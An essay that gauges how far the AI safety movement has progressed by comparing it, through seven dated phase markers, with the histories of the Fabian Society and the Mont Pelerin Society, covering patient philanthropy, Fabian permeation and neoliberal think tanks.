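# How far along is AI safety? Its history since 2000 beside those of the Fabian Society and the Mont Pelerin Society

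## What a patient ideas movement is, and how to tell its phases apart

AI safety is a research field and advocacy movement that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Its members worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of their technical work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The field has had organisations since 2000, when the Singularity Institute was founded. Much of its money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

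People in and around AI safety have compared it with two older groups. The Fabian Society, which a few middle-class Londoners founded in 1884, wanted Britain to reach socialism by gradual reform. The Mont Pelerin Society, which the economist Friedrich Hayek convened in 1947, wanted to revive free-market liberalism at a time when governments favoured planning. Both groups worked for decades before governments took up their ideas. If AI safety is developing in the same way, we should be able to say roughly how far along it is.

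The two societies were ideas movements, meaning organised efforts to change policy by first changing what educated and influential people believe. As Kerry Vaughan tells it in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016), a former fighter pilot named Antony Fisher asked Hayek whether he should enter politics. Hayek said no and advised him to reach teachers and writers first, because politicians would follow them. AI safety fits the definition less well, since some of its technical research could be useful even if no government acted on it. But a large part of the field tries to persuade researchers, officials and company leaders, and that part can be compared with the two societies.

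A patient ideas movement accepts decades without policy results in exchange for greater influence later. The Fabians took their name from Quintus Fabius Maximus, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by delay. In a pamphlet that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2018), they told members to wait as patiently as Fabius did and then to "strike hard". H. G. Wells objected that Fabius never did strike hard. His objection points to a difficulty in judging patient movements, which look much like failed ones for their first few decades.

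### Acting now or building capacity for later

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, have debated whether to wait, even when a cause is urgent. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, argues for what he calls patient philanthropy in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in two centuries. Later donors will also know more. A donor in 1820 could not have chosen anti-malarial bed nets, because nobody had invented them and nobody knew about germs. The interviewers raise the objections that a war might destroy the fund, its trustees might drift from its purpose, or humanity might destroy itself before anyone spends the money.

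Compound interest does not settle the matter, because the present might offer unusually good opportunities. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, therefore defines the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly then, rather than investing it. He doubts that the present scores especially high, for two reasons:

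- *Base rates.* Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential people ever is one in a hundred million. Lifting that to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about ten million, which means that the evidence multiplies the odds ten-million-fold. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance supplies a factor of around three.
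- *Induction.* A well-educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass resources on to the present than to spend them, because knowledge and opportunities have grown since. MacAskill expects them to go on growing.

This dispute is as much about AI as about philanthropy. MacAskill's main target is a view he attributes to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two founding thinkers of AI safety, that the first superintelligent machine could fix the course of the whole future. He replies that the case for this view rests on informal arguments, which are too weak to raise a probability from one in a hundred million to a substantial one. The strength of that reply depends on the starting figure, which in turn depends on how one defines the claim. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition and criticises both of his arguments.

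MacAskill has since changed his view. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, interviewed him again about five years later, it titled one chapter "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse list things to do at once, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries so that no small group can seize power. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, another Oxford philosopher, recommends hedging with a portfolio of work that makes sense whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, arrives next year or after 2040.

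Patient altruism is relevant even to the Fabians, who had hardly any money to save, because an altruist can also invest in people. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, and the definition in the EA Forum's *Patient altruism* entry also covers resources other than money. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, a post on the same forum, argues that most longtermist "spending" is really investment, because it pays for research, books, careers and community-building that should later bring in more supporters and sympathy. The post also claims that longtermism has "vastly outperformed the stock market" over twenty years in the resources it has gathered, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. A commenter adds that the returns count only if the people who end up holding the resources still share the original goals, a condition that matters for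 any movement.

So a group can spend all its money and still be patient, provided the money goes to students and institutes. Some patient donors do save, however. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported on a fund, based partly on Trammell's work, that aimed to raise $100 million and hold it for moments of acute need. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) shows mathematically that, in the simplest models, when patient and impatient donors support the same cause, the impatient donors pay for everything early on and the patient donors pay for everything afterwards. That result concerns only money, and it assumes there will be a later period in which to spend it. The Fabians never faced a date after which socialism would become impossible, but many people in AI safety think they do face such a deadline, and for them a strategy that takes forty years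 to work may be too slow.

### Where the comparison came from

Three texts did most to put the older movements in front of this audience, and only one of them concerns AI.

Vaughan wrote the first, in 2016, for effective altruists. He describes how the free-market economists around Hayek, whom he calls neoliberals, went from outcasts to the dominant school in economics over about forty years. He credits their long investment in academic standing, their willingness to describe an ideal society, and their care in finding and funding young scholars. He does not discuss AI safety. More careful than some of his readers have been, he warns that "nearly all successful movements and organizations rewrite their history" and that tactics from the 1940s may not work today. He adds that the neoliberals were lucky.

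The second text, Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), does concern AI. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which was then deciding how to build up the study of risks from advanced AI. He chose his cases partly by how closely they resembled that field as the foundation saw it in mid-2016, and partly by whether good sources existed. He studied bioethics most closely and did not cover the Fabians. His quicker studies covered neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement in the United States, and two fields that barely grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He calls these quicker studies impressionistic, and he doubts that the neoliberal method would work as well for ideas that do not happen to benefit rich backers.

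The Fabians entered the comparison through Alexander, who reviewed the history of the society by Edward Pease, one of its founders. Alexander says that Vaughan's essay got him interested. He recommends both groups to "aspiring intellectual movements" without naming effective altruism or AI safety. A later forum post, *The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement*, explicitly compared the Fabians to effective altruism, and a commenter there added the Mont Pelerin Society. The Fabian comparison thus reached AI safety through effective altruism, the movement that funds it.

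Vaughan and Alexander both chose their movements because those movements had succeeded. Alexander likens this to generals studying Napoleon. But studying only successful movements cannot show how many others lectured, published and waited in the same way and failed.

### Seven phase markers

The seven phase markers below are events that can be dated in the same way for all three movements, so they can be used to compare how far along each one is. They were devised for this comparison and are not an established model, and other tests will give somewhat different dates.

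| Marker | What it is | What dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | The movement gains its first lasting organisation | The founding meeting or registration of the oldest body that carries the cause into the later period without a break |
| Programme | The first text or set of demands that states the movement's full case | Publication of the first text from which an outsider could learn both what members think is wrong and what they want done |
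| Institution | A permanent body that produces research, teaching or argument for the cause | The year in which such a body opens with paid staff |
| Permeation | The Fabians' word for placing ideas and adherents inside existing parties, offices and organisations | The first year in which adherents hold influential posts in at least two organisations that the movement does not run |
| Opening | An outside event that discredits the prevailing view or forces the issue onto the agenda | The event itself, provided that senior politicians outside the movement then treat the question as one they must answer |
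| Adoption | A government enacts the movement's central demands in binding form | The date of enactment; a demand counts only if the movement had published it beforehand |
| Entrenchment | The adopted policies survive when opponents take office | The year in which opponents take office, once they have governed for a full term without repealing the policies |

Adoption and entrenchment together make up the payoff stage, the period in which earlier investment yields policy.

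Some of these tests rule out earlier dates. Free-market liberals met in Paris in 1938 and started an organisation, but the war interrupted it, so 1947 is the better founding date. The first Fabian pamphlet fails the programme test, since Pease admits that its authors "did not know how to go about" rebuilding society. The markers don't have to occur in the order of the table. Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, his warning against central planning, in 1944, three years before the Mont Pelerin Society first met. The dates for permeation and opening are the least reliable because they require the most judgement.

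The last two markers, adoption and entrenchment, are stricter than the everyday idea of a movement's "success". Suppose campaigners want a law requiring landlords to fit smoke alarms. After a terrible fire, the prime minister praises them in a speech, and the ten largest landlords sign a pledge to fit alarms. The campaigners now have attention and a voluntary promise, but any landlord who finds alarms expensive can stop fitting them. Two years later parliament passes the law, with fines, which counts as adoption. At the next election a party that opposed the law takes power and repeals it within months, so the law was never entrenched and landlords no longer have a legal duty to fit alarms. An observer who dated success from the speech would have declared it two years before that duty existed, and would have had no term for the later repeal. The campaigners would also have been unwise to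 disband at any point.

None of the markers establishes cause. The Fabians' True Radical Programme asked for an eight-hour working day, votes for women and salaries for members of parliament, among other things. Alexander observes that they got all of it, but allows that they may simply have backed causes that were going to win anyway. When a government does what a movement asked, each case needs its own evidence on whether the movement was the reason.

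Political scientists have better-tested models of parts of this process. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes three streams that run through a government largely independently of one another: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections and public mood. Sometimes a crisis or a change of government opens a "policy window", and advocates who have a proposal ready can join the three streams before it closes. The economist Milton Friedman, a member of the Mont Pelerin Society, made a similar point. In a remark that Vaughan quotes, he said that thinkers exist "to keep options open, to have available alternatives" for when events force a change. Kingdon's window corresponds to the opening in the table, and the programme and the institution are ways of having a proposal ready. But Kingdon mainly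 explains how an issue reaches the point of decision, and says less about whether the resulting law lasts.

Peter Hall covers that later stretch in "Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State" (1993). He distinguishes changes in a policy's settings, such as a tax rate, from changes in its instruments and from rare changes in its goals. A change of goals begins when the old doctrine cannot explain a growing number of failures. Authority then shifts to rival experts, the argument spreads from the ministries to the press and the parties, and the winners build their doctrine into the routines of government. That last step is close to entrenchment. But Hall drew his model from British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, when monetarism displaced Keynesian doctrine. That change was the Mont Pelerin Society's success in Britain, so the society would almost inevitably fit his model, and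 we would learn little from that fit about the other two movements.

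## The Fabian Society, 1884 to 1951

The Fabian Society split off from the Fellowship of the New Life, a club whose members hoped to improve society by first improving their own characters. Those who wanted to tackle poverty first met in London on 4 January 1884 and founded the new society. It has run continuously since, so the founding marker is easy to date. The new society's purpose was less clear. Its members, mostly civil servants and clerks, debated the abolition of money. In the year to March 1886, its income was less than £36.

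Two recruits gave the society direction. Bernard Shaw, not yet a playwright, joined in September 1884. Sidney Webb, a Colonial Office clerk who knew far more economics and statistics than the other members, joined the following May. With their friends Sydney Olivier and Graham Wallas, they developed most of the society's ideas until about 1900.

The society was always small. The Victorian Web's *Educate, Agitate, Organize* gives 31 members in 1884 and 116 in 1886, though the society's own records suggest fewer than 90 in the middle of 1886. It had 681 members in 1894, 730 in 1904 and 2,804 in 1913. Nearly all the growth after 1904 came in a short period just after the Labour Party won its first sizeable group of seats, while H. G. Wells was trying to turn the society into a mass movement. Membership fell between the wars and recovered in the 1940s, but never exceeded several thousand.

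### Programme and institution

Shaw wrote the society's first manifesto in 1884. He called for public ownership of land and equal political rights for women. He also wanted the state to compete with parents in providing happy homes for children, and he declared that the Fabians would rather face a civil war than another century of suffering. Edward Pease, later the society's secretary, objected to the declaration about civil war. Shaw told him not to worry, since nobody would ever offer them the choice. The manifesto did not mention wages, working hours or trade unions, and an outsider would have struggled to tell what the Fabians wanted a government to do.

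The True Radical Programme of 1887 had the opposite fault, listing practical demands with very little argument behind them. *Fabian Essays*, a book by seven members that the society published just before Christmas 1889, combined practical demands with the argument for them. Its publication is the best date for the programme marker. Until then most people in Britain associated socialism with barricades and Marx's theory of value. The essayists argued from the textbooks of respectable British economists and presented socialism as the next step for existing institutions, such as town councils.

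The book sold well for a work by mostly unknown authors. The society then had about 150 members and published the book itself, because the publisher it had approached would not use a printer that paid fair wages. The first thousand copies, at six shillings each, sold within a month. A shilling edition sold 5,000 copies before publication and some 20,000 more within a year, and English sales reached about 46,000 by the First World War. The society's membership doubled in the year to March 1891.

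The essayists had already given the whole book as lectures, and lecturing remained most of what Fabians did. Thirty-one speakers reported 721 lectures in the year to March 1889, mainly at working men's clubs in London. Three years later the total was 3,339. Shaw thought a competent propagandist had to prefer spending two or three evenings a week at dull committees and debates to going to the theatre.

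The London School of Economics, the society's best-known institution, began with a bequest. Henry Hutchinson, a retired magistrates' clerk from Derby who hardly knew Webb, died in 1894 and left between £9,000 and £10,000 to trustees, with Webb in charge, to be spent within ten years. A patient philanthropist, as described earlier, would have invested the money for longer. Webb made it last by using part of it to start the School, which opened in 1895.

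The school was an unusual project for a socialist movement. Webb wanted it to teach the best social science available, because he thought this would confirm the Fabians' views if they were right and that they should find out if they were wrong. Its first director, William Hewins, was not a socialist and later became a Conservative MP. From 1931 it employed Hayek, who later wanted free-market liberals to copy the socialists' success with intellectuals. Even so, 1895 is the most sensible date for the institution marker. A more lenient reading of the test would accept 1890, when the society began paying Pease £1 a week as a half-time secretary, but one part-time secretary is not really a research body.

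### How permeation worked

The Fabians tried to get their ideas into organisations that already had power, because they thought this was quicker and did not expect to win elections under their own name. Margaret Cole, who helped to run the society in the 1940s and wrote its history, called this "honeycombing". A Fabian would find the person who could act on a problem, give them facts and a draft, and then check that something happened. That person did not have to be a Fabian, and it sometimes helped if they were not.

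Early on, the Fabians tried to permeate the Liberal Party, to which most of them belonged or had belonged. Shaw asked the Liberal association of South St Pancras, which had about ten members, for a seat on its executive and got one immediately. Later Webb wrote a set of resolutions for a new Liberal programme, and Shaw took them to a meeting of fewer than twenty people. He moved them without reading most of them aloud, and the local candidate agreed to second them. That night the Fabians sent *The Star*, a London newspaper where Shaw worked, a report crediting the candidate with an admirable speech. The next day the candidate found the National Liberal Club in an uproar over his radicalism, and he decided to live up to the reputation. In 1891 the party's national federation adopted the Newcastle Programme, which contained a good deal of what the Fabians wanted.

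The story is weak evidence of Fabian influence, because Shaw told it about himself and many other radicals were pressing the Liberals for the same reforms. Pease, who knew everyone involved, thought nobody could estimate how much of the Newcastle Programme was due to the Fabians.

In London, Fabians held actual posts. Annie Besant and Stewart Headlam won seats on the London School Board in 1888. Six Fabians won election to the London County Council in 1892, and Webb soon took charge of its technical education. In the same year H. W. Massingham, a member of the society's executive, became assistant editor of the *Daily Chronicle*. 1892 is therefore a safe date for the permeation marker, although counting smaller posts could put it a year or so earlier.

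Permeation could fail if the politicians the Fabians were trying to influence lost interest. The Liberals took office in 1892 and did little for labour. In November 1893 Webb and Shaw attacked their record, department by department, in the article "To Your Tents, O Israel". Massingham resigned from the society and the *Chronicle* turned hostile. The Conservatives won the 1895 election, and the Fabians had no connections in that party.

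Surprisingly, the Fabians' best-documented success came under a Conservative government. English schooling had become unmanageable by 1900. Elected school boards ran some elementary schools and could fund them from local taxes. Churches ran others, which taught more than half the country's children and were short of money and staff. County and town councils ran technical education. When the courts ruled that school boards could not legally pay for anything beyond elementary teaching, ministers had to legislate.

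Webb had a plan ready, which he had put to a Fabian meeting in May 1899 as sixteen resolutions on schools. He had run technical education in London for most of the 1890s. He wanted to abolish the school boards, give all schools to the councils and support church schools with public money. Wallas thought the plan favoured the churches too much and fought it at meeting after meeting. He lost, but the members rewrote the text to meet objections where they could, which took until the end of 1900. Officials in Whitehall were so anxious to see it that the Fabians sent them the proofs. The society published it in January 1901 and quickly distributed 20,000 copies.

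The Education Act of 1902, which Arthur Balfour took through parliament, followed the plan closely and in places went beyond it. Balfour abolished even the school boards of the largest cities, which Webb had expected to be too strong to abolish, and made the councils pay for the church schools. While the bill was before parliament, the Fabians proposed changes on eighteen points, and by their own account nearly all of them were included in the Act. London had a separate Act in 1903. The society drafted thirteen amendments to it, and the House of Commons accepted eleven.

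The Fabians lost friends over the bill. Liberals, Nonconformists and most of the labour movement hated it because it made ratepayers fund church teaching. Wallas left the society in 1904, officially over a pamphlet on tariffs but largely because of the long quarrel over schools.

The general design of Webb's plan would probably have become law without the Fabians. The government had tried to give county councils authority over schools in a bill of 1896, five years before the society published anything on the subject. Robert Morant, the civil servant who did most to prepare the 1902 bill, wanted a single local authority for his own administrative reasons. The amendments are better evidence of Fabian influence, because somebody had to think of them and the Fabians wrote theirs down first. The Fabians had an expert in a relevant post and a finished text when ministers needed one, and they did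 not mind which party used it.

### Labour, the Poor Law and the welfare state

In their 1893 article Webb and Shaw had told the trade unions to form a party, raise £30,000 and put up fifty candidates. In 1906 the new Labour Party put up fifty, and 29 of them won. The Fabians did rather little to found the party. When unions and socialist groups set up the party's forerunner, the Labour Representation Committee, in February 1900, the society could send one delegate, who could choose one member of the committee's executive. Its delegate, Pease, took the seat himself. He represented some 700 people, while each trade unionist on the executive represented about 100,000. For several years his Fabian colleagues showed hardly any interest in his work there.

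The House of Lords' Taff Vale ruling of 1901 did more for the party than the Fabians did. It allowed an employer to sue a union for losses caused by a strike. Unions now needed allies in parliament, and the committee's affiliated membership more than doubled in two years.

The next large Fabian effort failed, at least at first. Britain still supported the destitute under the Poor Law, often by putting them in workhouses. In 1905 the government set up a royal commission on the system, whose members included Beatrice Webb, Sidney's wife and research partner. She disagreed with most of her colleagues, and in 1909 she and three others signed a Minority Report, which the Webbs had written. The Minority Report proposed to abolish the Poor Law, have specialised public services look after children, the sick and the old, and make the state responsible for preventing unemployment. The society sold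 about 6,000 copies of a cheap edition. The Treasury's solicitor threatened legal action over copyright, then backed down, and the government brought out an even cheaper edition.

Beatrice Webb ran an energetic national campaign for the report. The Liberal government ignored her scheme and in 1911 passed the National Insurance Act instead, under which workers paid contributions in return for help when they were ill and, in some trades, unemployed. The Fabians campaigned against the bill, though their admirers sometimes list National Insurance among the society's achievements. Parliament broke up the Poor Law only in stages, in 1929 and 1948.

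Sidney Webb had more success inside the Labour Party. In 1917 and 1918 he and Arthur Henderson, the party's secretary and a fellow Fabian, drafted a new constitution, whose Clause IV committed Labour to common ownership of the means of production. Webb also wrote the accompanying policy statement, *Labour and the New Social Order*. This is a clear case of a major party adopting a Fabian's words. But those words bound only the party, which did not win a parliamentary majority until 1945, and the constitution left the unions with most of the votes at party conferences.

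The Second World War created the opportunity for the measures of the 1940s. It brought Labour into a coalition in 1940 and made rationing, full employment and central direction of industry part of ordinary life. In December 1942 William Beveridge published his report on social insurance, which proposed to cover the whole population from cradle to grave. The report sold in huge numbers, and the leaders of every party had to explain what they would do about it.

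Labour won the election of July 1945 under Clement Attlee, who had joined the Fabians in 1907. More than half the Labour MPs in the new parliament belonged to the society. Between 1946 and 1948, parliament voted through National Insurance for everyone, the National Health Service, the end of the Poor Law, and public ownership of coal, railways and electricity. The adoption marker belongs in these years because a government then enacted the society's central demands together for the first time.

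Even this was only part of what the Fabians had wanted. Since 1887, every member had signed a statement of principles that called for the community to take over land and industrial capital, but by 1951 the state owned only about a fifth of the economy.

The Conservatives returned to office in October 1951. They sold most of the steel industry and much of road haulage, and introduced a charge for prescriptions. They kept the health service, the insurance scheme, and public ownership of the mines and railways. By the end of that parliament in 1955, they had not tried to dismantle the welfare state, so the entrenchment marker falls in 1951.

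### The demands of 1887, one by one

The proposals in The True Radical Programme became law at very different times, some of them well before the 1940s, so dating adoption to that decade obscures the early successes.

| Demand in 1887 | What became law, and when |
|---|---|
| Votes for all adults | Men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918; women on equal terms in 1928 |
| Public payment of MPs and election costs | Salaries for MPs in 1911; returning officers' costs in 1918 |
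| Shorter parliaments | A maximum of five years instead of seven, in 1911 |
| Heavier taxes on unearned income | A higher rate than on most earned income from 1907, with further increases in 1910 |
| Schooling at public expense | Most elementary schools free from 1891; state secondary schools free under an Act of 1944 |
| Free meals for schoolchildren | Councils gained the power to feed needy children in 1906; no law for all children |
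| Freedom for councils to run businesses | No single date; councils owned gas and water works before 1887 and gained further powers piecemeal |
| An eight-hour working day | Coal miners in 1908; no general law |
| Public ownership of the railways | 1947 |

Alexander slightly overstates the Fabians' success when he says they got everything they asked for. Britain has never had a general eight-hour law, and the Fabians' attempt to draft one in 1889 mostly showed how difficult it would be. Many workers did get an eight-hour day, but trade by trade and usually through their unions.

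When the Fabians succeeded depends on which of their demands is meant. Governments of three parties met some of them between 1891 and 1947. The Conservatives ended elementary school fees and completed women's suffrage, the Liberals paid MPs, and Labour bought the railways. In 1912, one Fabian could have cited school meals, salaries for MPs and the eight-hour day for miners as evidence that patience was already working. Another could have replied, just as truthfully, that socialism had not begun, because the railways, mines and land were still in private hands.

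### How much of this did the Fabians cause?

An admiring essay about the society on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Fabian demands that were later met and famous people who supported the Fabians. One reader was not convinced that they had caused much change, and replied that neither list shows they did. He pointed out that PlayPumps, a charity that connected children's roundabouts to water pumps, also had prominent backers, though its pumps worked badly.

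Several of the demands did not originate with the Fabians. The Chartists had asked for salaries for MPs and votes for all men in 1838, and John Stuart Mill moved a women's suffrage amendment in parliament in 1867. Pease himself rejected the legend that the Fabians were responsible for town-owned gas and water. Birmingham had taken over both in the 1870s because doing so was profitable and convenient. Pease also wondered whether Fabian advocacy had slowed the process in London by turning a business question into a party fight.

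Professional historians have mostly sided with the sceptics. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Fabians, treated the society's larger claims as legend in "The Fabians Reconsidered" (1964). He saw its members as outside the mainstream of the labour movement, speaking for a new class of salaried professionals, and pointed out that they had often been unenthusiastic about an independent workers' party. A. M. McBriar was more sympathetic. In *Fabian Socialism and English Politics* (1962) he examined the society's dealings with each party and found that it had influenced the Liberals less than Shaw claimed. He gave the Fabians more credit for the details of policy and for their work in London government.

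Much of the testimony to the contrary comes from people with a reason to give it. Shaw told a French researcher that the world had been "thoroughly Fabianised". Attlee ranked the Webbs, his fellow Fabians, among the greatest contributors to British socialism, but he did so in the preface to a Fabian pamphlet, Cole's *Beatrice and Sidney Webb*.

The forum essay gives a better answer, that some of the influence can be traced in documents, and cites the 1918 constitution, the Education Act and the London School of Economics. These are good examples, but they support different conclusions. The London School of Economics would not have been founded in 1895 without Webb. He also drafted the constitution, but Henderson and the unions had already decided that they wanted a national party with a programme, and they could have found another draftsman. Documents can show who wrote something, but they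 rarely show what would have happened without that person.

Comparing Britain with other countries gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the Fabians. Bismarck gave Germany health insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, largely to weaken the socialists. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Most of Western Europe had broadly similar welfare laws by 1950, though in most of the region no group like the Fabians had any influence. Britain would very likely have acquired some kind of welfare state anyway.

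The two world wars were the most powerful of the rival causes. By 1916 so many soldiers had lost the residence qualification for voting that parliament had to rewrite the rules, which gave supporters of women's suffrage their chance. The basic rate of income tax rose from about 6% to 30% during the First World War and never returned to its old level, which made large social programmes affordable. The government ran the railways in both wars and organised the hospitals into a national emergency service in the second, so Labour was partly making wartime arrangements permanent.

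The unions mattered almost as much. They paid for the Labour Party and supplied most of its early MPs, and the miners won their eight-hour law through their own organisation. Without the unions, no party would have been large enough to carry out the Fabians' programme.

Beveridge is harder to classify. He was a Liberal, and his plan rested on the kind of insurance contributions that the Fabians had fought in 1911, so in that respect he was a rival. But the Webbs had recommended him to Winston Churchill in 1908, which began his career in government, and Sidney Webb later chose him to direct the London School of Economics, where he stayed for eighteen years. He had also known the Minority Report since it appeared. The Fabians did not write the Beveridge Report and would have written a different one, but they had helped Beveridge reach the position from which he wrote it. Their influence was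 real, but far smaller than people claim when they say that a few thousand Fabians gave Britain its welfare state.

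## The Mont Pelerin Society, 1947 to 1997

Friedrich Hayek taught for nineteen years at the Fabians' London School of Economics, and he thought liberals could learn from the socialists. He used "liberal" in the usual European sense, to mean someone who favours free markets and limited government.

Twenty-six scholars met in Paris in August 1938 to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Most of them wanted a third way between socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire, which the Depression had discredited. The German economist Alexander Rüstow called this third way "neoliberalism". The scholars set up an organisation, but the war soon interrupted its work.

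Hayek tried again in April 1947, at a hotel near Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland. The reference entry *Mont Pelerin Society* counts 39 participants from ten countries, most of them economists. Milton Friedman, then 34, was among them. In the society's *Statement of Aims* (1947), the participants renounced propaganda and ties to any party, and said they only wanted to exchange views.

The Society did more or less what it had promised. Members read papers to one another for a week at a time, and nobody could speak for the rest. People who say the Society changed the world usually mean a looser network of professors, institutes and donors, many of whom knew one another from its meetings. Jeremy Lent, in Resilience's *How the neoliberals won* (2026), calls the Society "arguably the most successful change-making entity in modern history", but concedes that it had no master plan and that its members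 argued constantly.

The network was active in many countries, and the phase markers have different dates in each. Britain is the easiest to compare with the Fabians, so the dates below are for Britain unless stated otherwise.

### What the members wanted

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a government that plans the whole economy will end up controlling people's lives. The book was a surprise success. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999). But academics turned cold towards Hayek, and in 1945 British voters elected Labour in a landslide.

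An outsider could learn from the book what Hayek feared and, in outline, that he wanted competition under general laws and a minimum income for everyone. John Maynard Keynes liked the book but complained to Hayek that it never explained where to draw the line between good and bad intervention. So the book only just meets the programme test in 1944. Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom*, with its long list of specific demands, did not appear until 1962.

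The early programme was more moderate than the later one. Friedman (1951), in *Neo-Liberalism and its Prospects*, faulted nineteenth-century liberals for giving the state almost nothing to do. He wanted it to prevent monopoly, control the money supply by fixed rules and relieve poverty. Jackson, in *At the Origins of Neo-Liberalism*, finds that the first neoliberals saw central planning as their main enemy and tried to accommodate parts of the welfare state. Angus Burgin's history of the Society, *The Great Persuasion* (2012), describes how the Society gradually moved from this position towards Friedman's later, much less qualified defence of markets. The policies governments adopted around 1980 therefore differed from what many founders had in mind.

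### Hayek's theory of influence

Hayek, in *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), explained how he thought ideas come to govern politics:

1. Scholars and philosophers work out general ideas, but hardly anyone hears of these ideas directly from them.
2. "Secondhand dealers in ideas" choose which ones to pass on. Hayek called these people intellectuals. He included journalists, teachers, clergymen and cartoonists, and also scientists and doctors when they talk about subjects other than their own.
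3. Intellectuals know too little to judge most ideas on their merits, so they favour the ones that fit their general picture of the world. Their choices gradually form the climate of opinion.
4. Politicians act within that climate. Once the more active intellectuals accept a set of beliefs, Hayek wrote, its general acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible".

Rich opponents cannot easily stop this process. A newspaper's owner may be a conservative, but the staff know things he does not and decide the details themselves. Experts cannot stop it either. Hayek claimed that most economists had always opposed socialism, and that intellectuals had taken up the views of the minority who favoured it.

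Hayek gave two reasons why intellectuals leaned towards socialism. Able people who are content with society have many careers open to them, while the discontented tend to go into teaching and writing. Socialists also offered a picture of a whole new society, whereas liberals had won their main demands long ago and now argued about details.

Hayek concluded that liberals should stay out of politics. He thought an economist who advises ministers has to sound practical, and so stops developing ideas that excite intellectuals. He wanted thinkers with the "courage to be Utopian", who would argue for free trade outright and leave the compromises to politicians. He also warned them about business support, because a theorist who accepted it would lose credibility with the people who had to spread his ideas.

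The weak point of Hayek's argument is its evidence, which comes almost entirely from the rise of socialism. In Britain, the unions and two world wars caused much of what he attributed to intellectuals. He also did not say how long the process should take. Friedman, borrowing from the jurist A. V. Dicey, suggested in 1951 that law lags opinion by twenty years or more, because legislators act on the philosophy they absorbed in their youth. He thought opinion had already begun to turn against collectivism. His forecast was a good one for Britain, where Margaret Thatcher took office 28 years later.

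The theory looks less precise when applied to other cases. *The Tide in the Affairs of Men* (1989), by Milton Friedman and his wife Rose, dates the turn in British opinion to about 1950 and the turn in policy to 1978. For the United States it gives 1970 and 1980. The Friedmans add that most such dates could move by a decade or so. A lag between opinion and policy that can last ten years or thirty, with most dates uncertain by about a decade, fits almost any history.

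### Chicago, London and the donors

When Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, the Volker Fund, a charity built on a Kansas City home-furnishings fortune, paid his salary. Friedman and George Stigler had much more to do with establishing the Chicago school of economics than Hayek, who did not work in the economics department, though Vaughan credits him with it. Hayek did arrange for the Volker Fund to bring Aaron Director to Chicago, where Director helped to found law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules.

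Henry Manne, a law professor, later raised money to teach the subject to judges. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one of his seminars, according to Luke Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 paper, the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that judges ruled against regulators more often and used more economic language after attending. This is unusually good evidence, because it compares the same people with and without the movement's teaching.

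In Britain the main institution was the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA). Antony Fisher, whom Hayek had talked out of entering politics, set it up in 1955 and later supported it with profits from factory-farming chickens. Its first general director, Ralph Harris, started on 1 January 1957, so 1957 satisfies the institution test. In the United States the Foundation for Economic Education had employed staff since 1946.

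Harris and his editor, Arthur Seldon, asked academics to write short papers that applied market economics to current problems. Seldon told authors to ignore what politicians would accept. Harris later recalled that questioning state planning in those years was "like swearing in church". By 1987 the institute had produced more than 300 publications, and Fisher had helped create 36 similar institutes in 18 countries.

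Permeation is harder to date because the Society's members held chairs at several universities from the beginning, so counting professorships would make the test meaningless. Posts in politics and the press are closer to what the Fabians had in 1892, and by that standard 1975 is a safe date. That year Keith Joseph, who had long read the institute's papers, took charge of the Conservative Party's policy and research. Samuel Brittan, who had written for the institute, was already the chief economics commentator at the *Financial Times*.

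### Friedman and the crisis of the 1970s

Friedman added timing to Hayek's theory. In 1951 he wrote that ideas make little headway against a strong tide of opinion and get their chance when it slackens. The better-known version is in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, reproduced in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023): "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." He added that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. The economist Edward Lopez, in Carolina Journal's *Placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context*, argues that Friedman did not mean that reform is impossible without a crisis. Friedman wrote the passage after his own crisis had arrived, so it partly describes how he had succeeded.

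Friedman disagreed with Hayek more than their shared reputation suggests. In a 1986 speech, printed in Reason as *Where Are We on the Road to Liberty?*, he said he believed the public had turned against big government mainly because people had seen government programmes fail, not because of books, including his own. Ideas, he argued, only determined what form the reaction took. On Hayek's theory, a movement has to change what influential people believe, while on Friedman's it mainly has to have a workable plan when people become desperate for one, and it cannot choose when that will be.

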